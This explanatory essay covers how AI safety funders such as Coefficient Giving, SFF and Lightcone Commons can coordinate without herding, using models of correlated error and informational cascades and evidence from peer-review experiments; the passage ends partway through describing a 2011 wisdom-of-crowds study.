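# How AI safety funders can coordinate without copying each other's judgments

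## Why AI safety funders coordinate, and what they risk

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm through misuse or because people lose control of them. AI companies and government institutes pay for some of it, and much of the rest depends on philanthropy. A funder is a person, foundation, company or fund that decides how to spend its own money or money entrusted to it. An evaluator assesses projects and recommends grants, often part-time and sometimes for several funders at once.

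AI safety funders save time and money by talking to each other, sharing paperwork and splitting costs. But if they also share their opinions, they may make the same mistakes, and many funders can then end up making much the same decisions as a single funder would.

### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund, a platform where projects post public funding proposals, keeps a running digest of the field, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table gives its estimates as of 1 November 2026.

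| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Grantmaker and adviser, mainly for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Pools money from over a dozen donors |
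| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Platform for several funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15m | $40m | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Training organisation that makes fast grants |
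| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10m | German fund backed by the investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Open platform with public proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, expects to give four times as much as the next-largest funder and more than the other twelve combined. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. By that measure, funding is about as concentrated as it would be with three funders of equal size.

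Many of the figures are best guesses. Longview's $200m was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100m is a ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare. Even Coefficient's total depends on what one counts. Manifund added up $409m for 2025 from two public grant lists. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351m, up from $168m in 2024.

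Some money also appears in two rows. Coefficient supports BlueDot, for example, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture much. The overlap among donors matters more for independence, because three rows of the table draw on the same fortune. Moskovitz and Tuna are the main source of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also paying for $29m of the $63m recommended in SFF's main 2026 round, and he helped to fund the first round at Lightcone Commons.

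Anthropic's IPO in the autumn of 2026 may soon change the field. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown. Whoever directs the AI safety money will have to choose between giving it to an existing funder and setting up a new one.

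### What funders gain by working together

The most obvious benefit of coordination is less duplicated due diligence. Before making a grant, a careful funder checks an applicant's legal status, accounts and references, looks for conflicts of interest and asks whether the applicant can use the money. Matt Brooks's team, which runs a public database of projects seeking money, complained in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that every funder gathers the same information from scratch, while applicants answer the same questions on five slightly different forms. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and each chooses grantees in its own way, so their checks can overlap.

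Coordination also leaves fewer gaps. A funder who can see what others have funded can look for good projects that nobody has funded, which are often small and outside the usual networks.

Funders also coordinate to avoid waiting for each other to pay. Lightcone Commons says that in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last". Suppose two funders both value a laboratory, and either would pay for it alone if necessary. Each does better if the other pays, because it can spend the money it saves on projects that only it cares about. So both hold back, and the laboratory runs short of money. Agreeing on how to split the cost removes the reason to hold back.

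Funders can also warn each other about projects that may do harm. One funder may know something damning about a project from an old grant or a private reference. Without a warning, its leaders can keep applying until they find a funder who doesn't know. This is an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

### Several funders or one large one

A single large funder would seem to secure all of these gains, because it would check each applicant once, know about all its own grants and have nobody to wait for. The case for having several funders is based on the harm that a single funder's mistakes could do.

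An organisation that gets most of its budget from one funder can close because of a single decision, made in a hurry and under uncertainty, so it has good reason to plan around that funder's preferences. To speed up its grantmaking, Coefficient Giving changed its rules so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Many of its top grantees want no single funder to supply half or more of their money, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

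A dominant funder's blind spots also become the field's. The best evidence is Coefficient's admission, against its own interest, that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. By 2025 it was trying to catch up. In the meantime AISTOF had been independently funding some of that work, which Coefficient welcomed. Coefficient's main backer, Good Ventures, also declines some grants that Coefficient recommends, including some to conservative groups working on AI policy. For such reasons, Coefficient believes it can usually point outside donors to AI safety opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in the field. That estimate deserves some discount because Coefficient is looking for donors to advise.

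A $100m grant and a $100,000 seed grant also call for different timetables, checks and levels of risk tolerance, and no single organisation is likely to be good at making both.

A lone funder can also run out of money or lose its reputation. In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable foundation collapsed with it. Having several funders reduces this risk only if they don't all get into trouble at once, and they might. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have large financial stakes in AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have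 guessed higher. Such a loss could force several funders to cut their grants at the same time, even if they have separate staff and opinions.

There are good arguments against having more funders, and people who favour more funders concede several of them. New foundations would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers. If they all hired from the same circle, they would probably think alike, and the field would pay more overhead without gaining independent judgment. The new foundations' first grants would probably be worse than Coefficient's. Two funders can each make a large grant for the same need, and avoiding that takes effort from both. More funders also means a greater chance that at least one will back a harmful project. These objections are stronger against a hundred small foundations than against a handful of large, professional ones that compare notes. A dominant funder can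 also make a harmful grant, and it has no peer to dissuade it.

The strongest case for building on existing grantmaking organisations is that grantmakers are scarcer than money. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30m in the first year. If the post stays empty, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has seen how they turned out. It also has private information about grantees that a new foundation could not get for years. Much of its work is now identifying missing organisations and recruiting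 people to found them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

In the replies to that post, Scott Alexander, a blogger who has served as an evaluator for SFF, challenged the argument, saying he could name five organisations able to use another $10m each. SFF hires part-time evaluators who look into projects for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander reasoned that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

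Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may want funders other than Coefficient. Its extra spending may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or nobody may have had time to evaluate it yet. He also doubted some of SFF's latest grants because of specific things he knew about the recipients, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen differently. Another commenter, Larks, concluded that it would be very useful if Coefficient told SFF which of these reasons applied to which applicant.

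That suggestion weakens the case for concentration. If the large funder's advantage is its knowledge, it can share some of that knowledge and let others decide. It cannot share everything, since grantees tell funders things in confidence and experience is hard to convey in writing. The shortage of grantmakers is also partly due to hiring standards. Coefficient received over 1,500 applications for its vacancies, according to an email from Coefficient that a rejected applicant posted. In lukeprog's account, Coefficient would rather leave a post empty than hire below its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. That may be wise, but another funder could choose differently.

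Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it. Muehlhauser was recruiting. Some of those who argue for spreading money more widely advise donors or manage smaller funds, and stand to receive part of it. Lightcone Commons and its evaluators take a 5% fee on grants that pass through the platform.

### Five things that funders can share

"Coordination" covers several quite different practices. Funders can share money, facts, verdicts, evaluators or objections, and each affects their independence in its own way.

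Funders share money by putting it into a pooled fund, which has one selection process. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one, the Alignment Project, with a coalition of partners. New partners have brought it to £27m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Donors to a pooled fund openly give up a separate say over that money.

One person can check facts for every funder, such as whether a charity is registered, how many months of cash it has left, and who else has promised to fund it. Five funders who rely on one careful check lose little, although a mistake in it will affect all five.

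*We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes publishing both facts and verdicts, which are opinions about whether a project deserves money. Applicants would keep a profile up to date, and experienced reviewers would list their favourite projects with reasons. A newcomer with $500,000 to give could then quickly find fifteen projects that several trusted people think excellent. However, this would also send one newcomer after another to the same fifteen projects.

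Funders who keep their money separate can still rely on the same evaluators. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can read the applications and most of the evaluations and decide alone, or delegate some of the money to any participating evaluator. If two funders delegate to the same evaluator, one person's judgment directs both sums. The pool of people is also small. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and is one of the fifteen evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November 2026.

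Unlike other verdicts, a single objection may be enough to stop a grant. In 2026, SFF began asking a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed.

In practice, facts and verdicts are hard to separate. A grantmaking.ai profile can include the status of a project's applications to other funders. If Coefficient has not decided yet, knowing that helps the next funder judge how much money the project still needs. If Coefficient has said no, that is also a fact, but it reveals Coefficient's verdict without the reasons. Muehlhauser's list of reasons shows that an outsider could easily misread even the absence of a grant, which might mean that Coefficient thinks poorly of the project or only that nobody there has had time to look at it.

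A funder who treats that silence as a judgment and follows it is herding, which means following other people's decisions or verdicts instead of making one's own assessment. Five funders who each study a good laboratory and all decide to support it are not herding. Herding can make sense for an individual funder, since a newcomer may well do better by copying a grantmaker with ten years' experience. But it harms the field, because funders who make the same mistakes add less than the same number of funders judging independently. If AISTOF had taken its view of technical safety research from Coefficient, that research would have had less money in the years when Coefficient was slow.

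To evaluate any arrangement between funders, then, we need to know what they share, and whether sharing it preserves the benefits of working together or leads them all to decide as a single funder would.

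## How shared errors cancel the benefit of many funders

Correlated errors, where several funders make mistakes about the same projects, undermine the benefit of having many funders. Agreement among funders is not a warning sign in itself, because good judges tend to agree about good projects.

A funder's score for a project is the project's true quality plus an error. Two funders' scores can rise and fall together because both funders recognise quality, because their errors are alike, or both. For example, their scores might have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If quality varies as much from project to project as the errors do, two funders with completely independent errors would show that correlation. If the projects hardly differ in quality, the same 0.5 means that the errors themselves correlate at about 0.5. Counting how often funders agree is therefore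 not enough to tell shared error from good judgment. Someone would have to check whether the funders still lean the same way on projects of equal quality, which requires knowing how projects turned out, including how the rejected ones would have done with money.

### How many judges a group is worth

Suppose n funders score a project and someone averages the scores. Each funder's errors average zero over many projects and have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). The errors of any two funders have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors consists of n individual variances of σ² each, plus n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, counting every pair twice. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

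variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m fully independent funders, r is zero and the variance is σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges, which is how many fully independent judges would be as accurate on average as this correlated group:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten funders whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent funders. As the number of funders grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 it never exceeds two, however many funders there are.

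| Error correlation r | 3 funders | 5 funders | 10 funders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Three funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide more information than any number of funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

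The formula assumes that every pair of funders is equally correlated, which is rarely true. If nine funders all use one evaluator's verdict and a tenth judges alone, the ten are worth two independent judges, but only if the tenth funder's opinion counts as much as the other nine combined. A plain average of all ten is worth only 1.2 independent judges, so the tenth funder's disagreement deserves much more weight than a head count would give it.

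If judges' accuracy has been measured, it can also be compared with how much they agree. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, gives a 1978 formula by the psychologist Hogarth that uses the correlation between a judge's scores and the truth. Suppose that correlation is 0.5 for each of ten judges. If they agree only because they all partly see the truth, their scores will correlate with each other at 0.25 (0.5²), and the average of their scores will correlate with the truth at 0.88. If their scores instead correlate with each other at 0.5, the extra agreement is shared error. The average then correlates with the truth at only 0.67, and adding more judges of the same kind can never raise that correlation above 0.71.

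Judges' errors can correlate even when the judges have never talked. In Broomell and Budescu's analysis, this correlation depends a lot on how strongly the cues that judges use correlate with each other. For example, grantmakers may look at an applicant's publications, university and references. Applicants from famous universities also tend to have more impressive publications and references, so two grantmakers may weigh the three cues quite differently and still overrate the same people.

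A funder who hears several opinions usually doesn't know r. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) looked for the strategy with the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation between sources. For a yes-or-no choice about something that is either good or bad, that strategy uses one source and ignores the rest. Few funders should be so pessimistic, but a funder who counts five endorsements as five pieces of evidence makes the opposite assumption, that r is zero, usually without checking.

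### When one yes is enough

Funders usually make separate decisions about their own money rather than averaging their scores, and a small project can often go ahead as soon as one of them agrees. Having many funders therefore gives a good project many chances, but these are lost when errors are correlated, because the funders then tend to reject the same good projects.

Suppose five funders consider a good project, and each wrongly rejects it with probability 0.6. If they judge independently, all five reject it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If they all follow one verdict, the project goes unfunded 60% of the time. If they share a verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, it goes unfunded about 34% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.08).

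| How the funders decide | Good project rejected by all 5 | Rejected by all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8% | 0.6% |
| Sharing a verdict half the time | 34% | 30% |
| Always sharing a verdict | 60% | 60% |

When funders share a verdict half the time, the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. Compared with independent errors, this triples the variance of five funders' average score, but it more than quadruples the chance that all five miss a good project. With ten funders, the variance is 5.5 times as large and the chance of a miss is 50 times as large. The chance of a miss grows more because independent probabilities of rejection multiply, so each extra independent funder cuts that chance by the same proportion and it soon becomes tiny. Averaging reduces variance much more slowly, so shared errors have less of a benefit to cancel. If funders share a verdict half the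 time, adding more of them can never bring the chance of a miss below 30%.

The result changes for projects that need several funders. A laboratory that wants less than half of its money from any one funder, as many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees do, needs at least three. With the same error rate, at least three of five independent funders say yes only 32% of the time, whereas five funders who share one judgment all say yes 40% of the time. Each funder is more likely to be wrong than right about this laboratory, so requiring a majority of independent judgments hurts it. Independence most helps small, unusual projects that need only one funder. However, a harmful project that needs only one funder can also go ahead if a single funder mistakenly says yes.

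### Informational cascades

Funders can end up sharing a verdict without planning to, through an informational cascade. This is a sequence of decisions in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those who decided earlier. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* set out the theory in 1992.

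Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. Each funder investigates and reaches a finding, positive or negative, that is right 70% of the time. The funders decide in turn whether to fund it, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the findings behind them.

1. Ana approves if her finding is positive and rejects if it is negative, so her decision reveals her finding.
2. Ben can work out what Ana found. If his finding agrees with hers, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and we can assume that he follows his own.
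3. Carla sees two approvals, but her own finding is negative. The odds that the project is good are (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) to (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 7 to 3. She should approve it.

Carla would have approved whether her finding was positive or negative, so later funders learn nothing about the project from her decision. The fourth funder is in the same position as Carla, and so is every funder after that. If ten approvals came from ten separate positive findings, the odds that the project was good would be almost 4,800 to 1. In a cascade that began with Ana and Ben, the odds after ten approvals are still only 49 to 9.

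Ana and Ben are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the next two funders start over. The chance that the funders end up in the wrong cascade is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. A cascade will almost certainly have begun by the time ten funders have decided.

A funder judging alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying makes sense for each funder who does it. But the group leaves most of its information unused. A majority of eleven independent findings would be wrong only 7.8% of the time, and the eleventh funder could have matched that if all the others had published their findings as well as their decisions.

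The 15.5% depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. If Ben tosses a coin, his approval is weaker evidence, because he might have approved despite a negative finding. Carla should still follow two approvals, but by the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derived for this case, the chance of a wrong cascade is 24.7%, which is not much better than the chance of error when judging alone.

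This can happen even if nobody is foolish or timid. Carla is no worse off for ignoring her own finding, but doing so deprives everyone after her of a piece of evidence. Banerjee illustrates this with 100 people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. Before anyone looks for evidence, A seems very slightly better. Ninety-nine people then get evidence for B, and one gets evidence for A. If that one person chooses first, all 100 rationally eat at A.

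### Why rejections are the bigger worry

Grant applications resemble another early example of a cascade, a paper submitted to one journal after another. Because one acceptance ends the search, only rejections can cascade, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. A referee who knows that two other journals have turned a paper down has good reason to doubt it. Similarly, the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), reports that transplant patients have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

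If a good project applies to the same five funders one after another, and each knows about the earlier rejections, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two, Ana and Ben, both reject it. Every later funder should then reject it too. If the funders couldn't see each other's decisions, the chance that all five would reject it would be 0.24%.

That assumed half of all applicants deserve money. Suppose only 40% do. If Ana rejects a project that Ben likes, their findings cancel out, leaving Ben with the original 40% odds, so he should reject it too. A single rejection then starts a cascade, and 30% of good projects never get a grant. A selective funder usually expects little of an unknown applicant, so this case may be closer to real grantmaking than the textbook version with even odds.

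Funding can also limit the copying of approvals, but not of rejections. Once three funders have approved a project, it may have all the money it can use, which gives a fourth a reason to look elsewhere. A rejected project still needs money, so no similar change in its needs prompts another funder to reassess it.

Doing without other people's decisions has a price as well. The rejections that bury some good projects also stop many bad ones.

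### When the best-informed funder goes first

Letting the most knowledgeable funder decide first can leave the group worse off. Suppose Ana's findings are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Ben should now defer to her whenever they disagree, and so should everyone after him, because his decision no longer adds any information. The whole group is then wrong 29% of the time, almost twice as often as when all were equally accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest than if the first is slightly more accurate.

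Following Ana can be better than a cascade among equals if she is much better informed than the others. In this example, she would have to be right more than about 84.5% of the time. Coefficient Giving might be that accurate about organisations it has funded for years, because it has private information about them. Such confidence would be hard to justify for a new team in an unfamiliar area. The 2021 survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts still do something similar.

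Banerjee found that a group can do better if its early members can't see each other's choices and later members can see them all. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient who wants a second medical opinion might not tell the second doctor what the first one said. The second doctor can then add evidence of their own, and the patient can still use both opinions.

### How far the cascade model fits funders

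A cascade contains very little evidence, so one public finding as informative as a single funder's private evidence can be enough to make the next funder use their own evidence again, even after fifty approvals. A long list of backers is therefore a poor guide to how well a project would hold up under critical review.

The model also allows only yes or no, while funders choose amounts. A $50,000 grant reveals more doubt than a $500,000 one would, and Banerjee expected herding to be weaker where people can vary the size of their investment. The 2021 survey quantifies this on a scale where a bad project is worth 0 and a good one 1. When findings are right 70% of the time, going from three possible choices to five cuts the typical error of the eventual choice from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But at 51%, barely better than chance, even 49 choices are no better than three. A grant's size also depends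 partly on what the applicant asked for, so it reveals the funder's confidence only roughly.

Funders with different goals have less reason to copy each other. If one funder cares about AI policy and another about technical research, the second learns little from the first's rejection of an applicant. Cascades then tend to start later or not at all. Some funders may also have very strong evidence, such as years of working with an applicant, and will act on it even when other funders disagree. If evidence can be arbitrarily strong, the group eventually reaches the right answer, although this can take a very long time.

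The effort of investigating has the opposite effect. In the basic model everyone gets a finding without effort, but a grantmaker needs days or weeks to check an applicant properly. According to the 2021 survey, if collecting evidence takes even a little effort, people eventually stop doing it. This is worse than collecting evidence and ignoring it, because nobody has a private finding that might later correct the group. Experiments on social influence test how far real people behave this way.

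### Shared sources and worried grantmakers

A shared source can produce the same pattern of decisions as a cascade for a different reason. Suppose five funders decide on the same afternoon, without seeing each other's decisions, but all rely on a glowing reference from one senior researcher. They have the same evidence, so if the reference is misleading, all five will be misled, even though none of them copied another or ignored private evidence. Hiding their decisions from each other would not help. They need a second source, or at least to know that they are all using the same one. A shared scoring algorithm raises the same problem.

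Reputation gives people another reason to follow each other, even when they have good evidence of their own and believe it. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore substantive private information. This is bad for society but can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market. In the model, smart managers get useful information and others get only noise, but no manager knows which kind they are. Employers judge managers by their decisions and the results. Smart managers tend to get similar information, so a manager who disagrees with a colleague makes both of them look less smart.

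Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required smart managers' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that it generally doesn't, and that it's usually enough for expectations to favor one outcome.

For example, suppose that 55% of projects of some type succeed and that grantmakers' findings are right 70% of the time on average. Ana approves a project. Ben's finding is negative, which brings the chance of success back down to 55%. The grant is worth its cost only if the chance is above 60%, so Ben would say no if the money were his own. But he is an employee, and people will judge him by whether his call matched the outcome. Success is still more likely than failure, so he looks better on average if he says yes.

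Reputational herding can therefore occur without an informational cascade, and vice versa. Ben already has the evidence he needs to make the right decision, so more of the same evidence may not help him. It would help more to judge him by his reasons, or to let him record his opinion before he hears Ana's. Wealthy donors who choose their own grants have less to fear for their careers than the staff of large foundations or part-time evaluators who hope for another appointment. In grantmaking, the pressure is probably strongest towards rejection, because people can see who approved a failed grant, but hardly anyone finds out what a rejected project would have achieved.

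### Can sharing evidence do harm too?

Even sharing findings can make a community less reliable, though so far it has looked safer than sharing verdicts. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found such a case in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), where he simulated researchers who repeatedly choose between an established method and a new one. The new method is slightly better, but nobody knows this. In each round, the researchers use whichever method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

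If bad luck makes the new method do badly at first and everyone hears about it, everyone may drop it, and nobody then collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. If fewer researchers hear the early results, a few may carry on with the new method long enough to discover that it works. In simulations with ten researchers and two methods with success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the group settles on the better method about 89% of the time if everyone shares results with everyone, and about 97% if each researcher shares with only two neighbours.

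The researchers see each other's actual results, so this is not a cascade. They go wrong because their beliefs determine what they test next. Funders could make the same mistake. If two early grants in a new research area disappoint and every funder hears the details, they may all leave the area, even though two grants are very little evidence. A funder who hadn't heard might make a third grant and learn more about the area.

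Zollman also found that such a community is more reliable but slower. The delay is a serious drawback for funders who think advanced AI will arrive soon.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, 2016) also changed the simulation settings and found that the advantage of limited communication does not hold in general. It appears when the problem is hard, such as when success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. When the better method is easier to recognise, it matters much less who talks to whom. They concluded that only results that survive such changes should guide real communities, and that cutting communication is "a robustly poor recommendation".

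AI safety funding may well be one of the hard cases, since there are few grants in any one area and their results are noisy, but nobody has measured whether it is. A funder who stops reading other funders' results would certainly lose information, and the benefit is uncertain. Across these models, a community consistently does better if it keeps some variety of approach for a while before settling on one. Funders can maintain that variety without secrecy. For example, one of them could commit to a promising but unpopular research area for three years while reading everyone else's results and publishing its own.

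## Evidence that evaluators and funders follow each other

In an informational cascade, people copy each other because copying makes sense for each of them. Experiments can show how much weight people give to others' opinions, and whether groups judge better or worse as a result. The main experiments tested medical researchers, students and internet volunteers, and a few field studies covered companies, governments and small donors. None studied AI safety funders, so anything the results suggest about those funders is an inference.

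### Reviewers who saw other reviewers' scores

The closest evidence comes from medical research. In 2017, Harvard Medical School helped run a competition for ideas about using computation to solve health problems, with awards of $500 and $1,000. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues built an experiment into the review process, which they describe in *Social Influence among Experts*. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals, with about nine reviewers per proposal. The reviewers didn't know who the applicants or the other reviewers were.

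Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. The researchers then showed most reviewers a made-up range of scores, such as "2–5", and said it came from other reviewers. The whole range was always either above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers could then change their scores, but only the original scores counted towards the awards.

Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, usually by one point and almost always towards the other reviewers' scores. None of the reviewers in a small control group, who could change their scores but didn't see anyone else's, did so, which shows that the changes came from seeing other opinions and not from having a second look.

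Because everyone was anonymous, reviewers had little reason to worry about looking foolish, and they probably treated the other scores as information. Funders usually know whose opinion they are hearing, which could add pressure to agree but also lets them give more weight to people with a good record.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combines the data from this experiment with data from a second one, so the two papers report two experiments in total. The second competition had more at stake, with five awards of up to $50,000 for research on microbes in the human body. Ninety-two evaluators scored 50 proposals from 1 to 9. This time the made-up scores were randomly low (1–3), medium (4–6) or high (7–9), regardless of the evaluator's own score.

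Across both experiments, evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut their scores by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45 points. Both figures are relative to evaluators whose own score fell within the range they saw.

### Do low scores count for more?

Lane and colleagues concluded that criticism sways experts more easily than praise does. The evidence is strong at the ends of the scale but weaker in the middle.

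In the first experiment, reviewers lowered very high scores (7 or 8 out of 8) 64% of the time but raised very low scores (1 or 2) only 24% of the time. However, reviewers who gave very high scores could only see lower ones, and those who gave very low scores could only see higher ones. Perhaps criticism is more persuasive, or perhaps people who give very low scores think they have found a fatal flaw and praise from strangers won't change their minds.

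Scores in the middle of the scale allow a fairer test, because chance decided whether a reviewer saw higher or lower scores. In the first experiment, reviewers changed about half of these middle scores whichever they saw. Across the two experiments, middle scores fell by 0.63 points when reviewers saw lower scores and rose by nearly the same amount, 0.56, when they saw higher ones. The gap is wider, at 0.66 against 0.50, among reviewers who started with the same score. It is wider still when each reviewer's reactions to several proposals are compared, but that estimate rests on only 141 people and is less precise.

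The pattern at the ends of the scale may matter most for unusual projects, which often depend on one enthusiast. Suppose a safe proposal gets two 5s and a risky one gets an 8 and a 2, so both average 5. If the risky proposal's two reviewers then see each other's scores and change their own by one point at the rates in the first experiment, its average will fall to about 4.8, because the enthusiast is much more likely to change their score than the sceptic. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why agencies ask for high-risk, high-reward research while applicants believe cautious proposals win.

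In the second experiment, evaluators also had to explain why they had or hadn't changed their scores. When they saw scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments were about the proposal's merits, such as its design or likely impact, compared with 74% when they saw higher scores and 62% when they saw similar ones. In many of the other comments, evaluators only expressed confidence in their original score or noted that other reviewers agreed with it.

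One evaluator lowered a proposal's score from 5 to 3 after seeing a range of 1–3, and explained that the applicants had not said how they would deal with a factor that could distort their results. This criticism may well have been right, but the researchers had picked the low scores at random. Evaluators who look for weaknesses can usually find some. So if a funder writes a long list of a project's flaws after hearing that it was turned down elsewhere, the list is weaker evidence than if the funder had written it before hearing that.

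Seeing other scores could also have changed who won. Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the made-up scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 25% of these reviews, raised them in 9% and left the rest unchanged. Four of the top ten proposals in the first competition, and two of the top five in the second, would have lost their places.

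The 160 reviews covered 72 proposals, or little more than two reviews each, so changing a single score by one point can reorder the ranking. The ranking would probably be more stable with nine reviewers per proposal.

Neither paper followed the proposals to see which would have led to good research, so the new winners might have been better or worse than the old ones. Evidence of this kind is still scarce. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed randomised experiments within real peer review at journals, conferences and funders, and found that researchers had done little to establish cause and effect.

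### Who changes their mind

Reviewers changed 46% of their scores when the other reviewers supposedly came from a different discipline and 48% when they supposedly came from the same one. Other things being equal, they should have given more weight to scores from the other discipline, because a second opinion is worth more from someone who is likely to make different mistakes. Some reviewers may not have noticed which discipline was given. But if funders behave in the same way, five endorsements from one circle of friends will sway them as much as five from people who have never met.

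In Teplitskiy and colleagues' analysis, the most-cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Women changed their scores about 13 points more often than men, and the difference was largest in fields with few women. Both estimates control for career stage and reviewers' stated confidence.

There was no sign that the people who stood firm were better reviewers. The researchers measured the quality of a review by how close its score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores. By this measure, men and women did about equally well, and citations were almost unrelated to quality (a correlation of 0.06). The measure is imperfect, because a reviewer who disagrees with everyone may be right. Still, the results suggest that when experts share scores, the outcome shifts towards those least willing to change theirs, whether or not they know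 more.

In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, Teplitskiy said that "it's generally good to take other opinions into account", but was mainly concerned that some groups do so more than others. A small funder who compares notes with a famous one may similarly be the one who defers more. If the small funder always gives way, both will end up with the famous funder's opinion, even about projects the small funder knows better.

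### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Nobody knows the right score for a grant proposal, so these experiments cannot show whether influence makes judgments more accurate. Other researchers have studied this using questions with known answers.

The best-known experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students estimated quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and earned money for accurate answers. They answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

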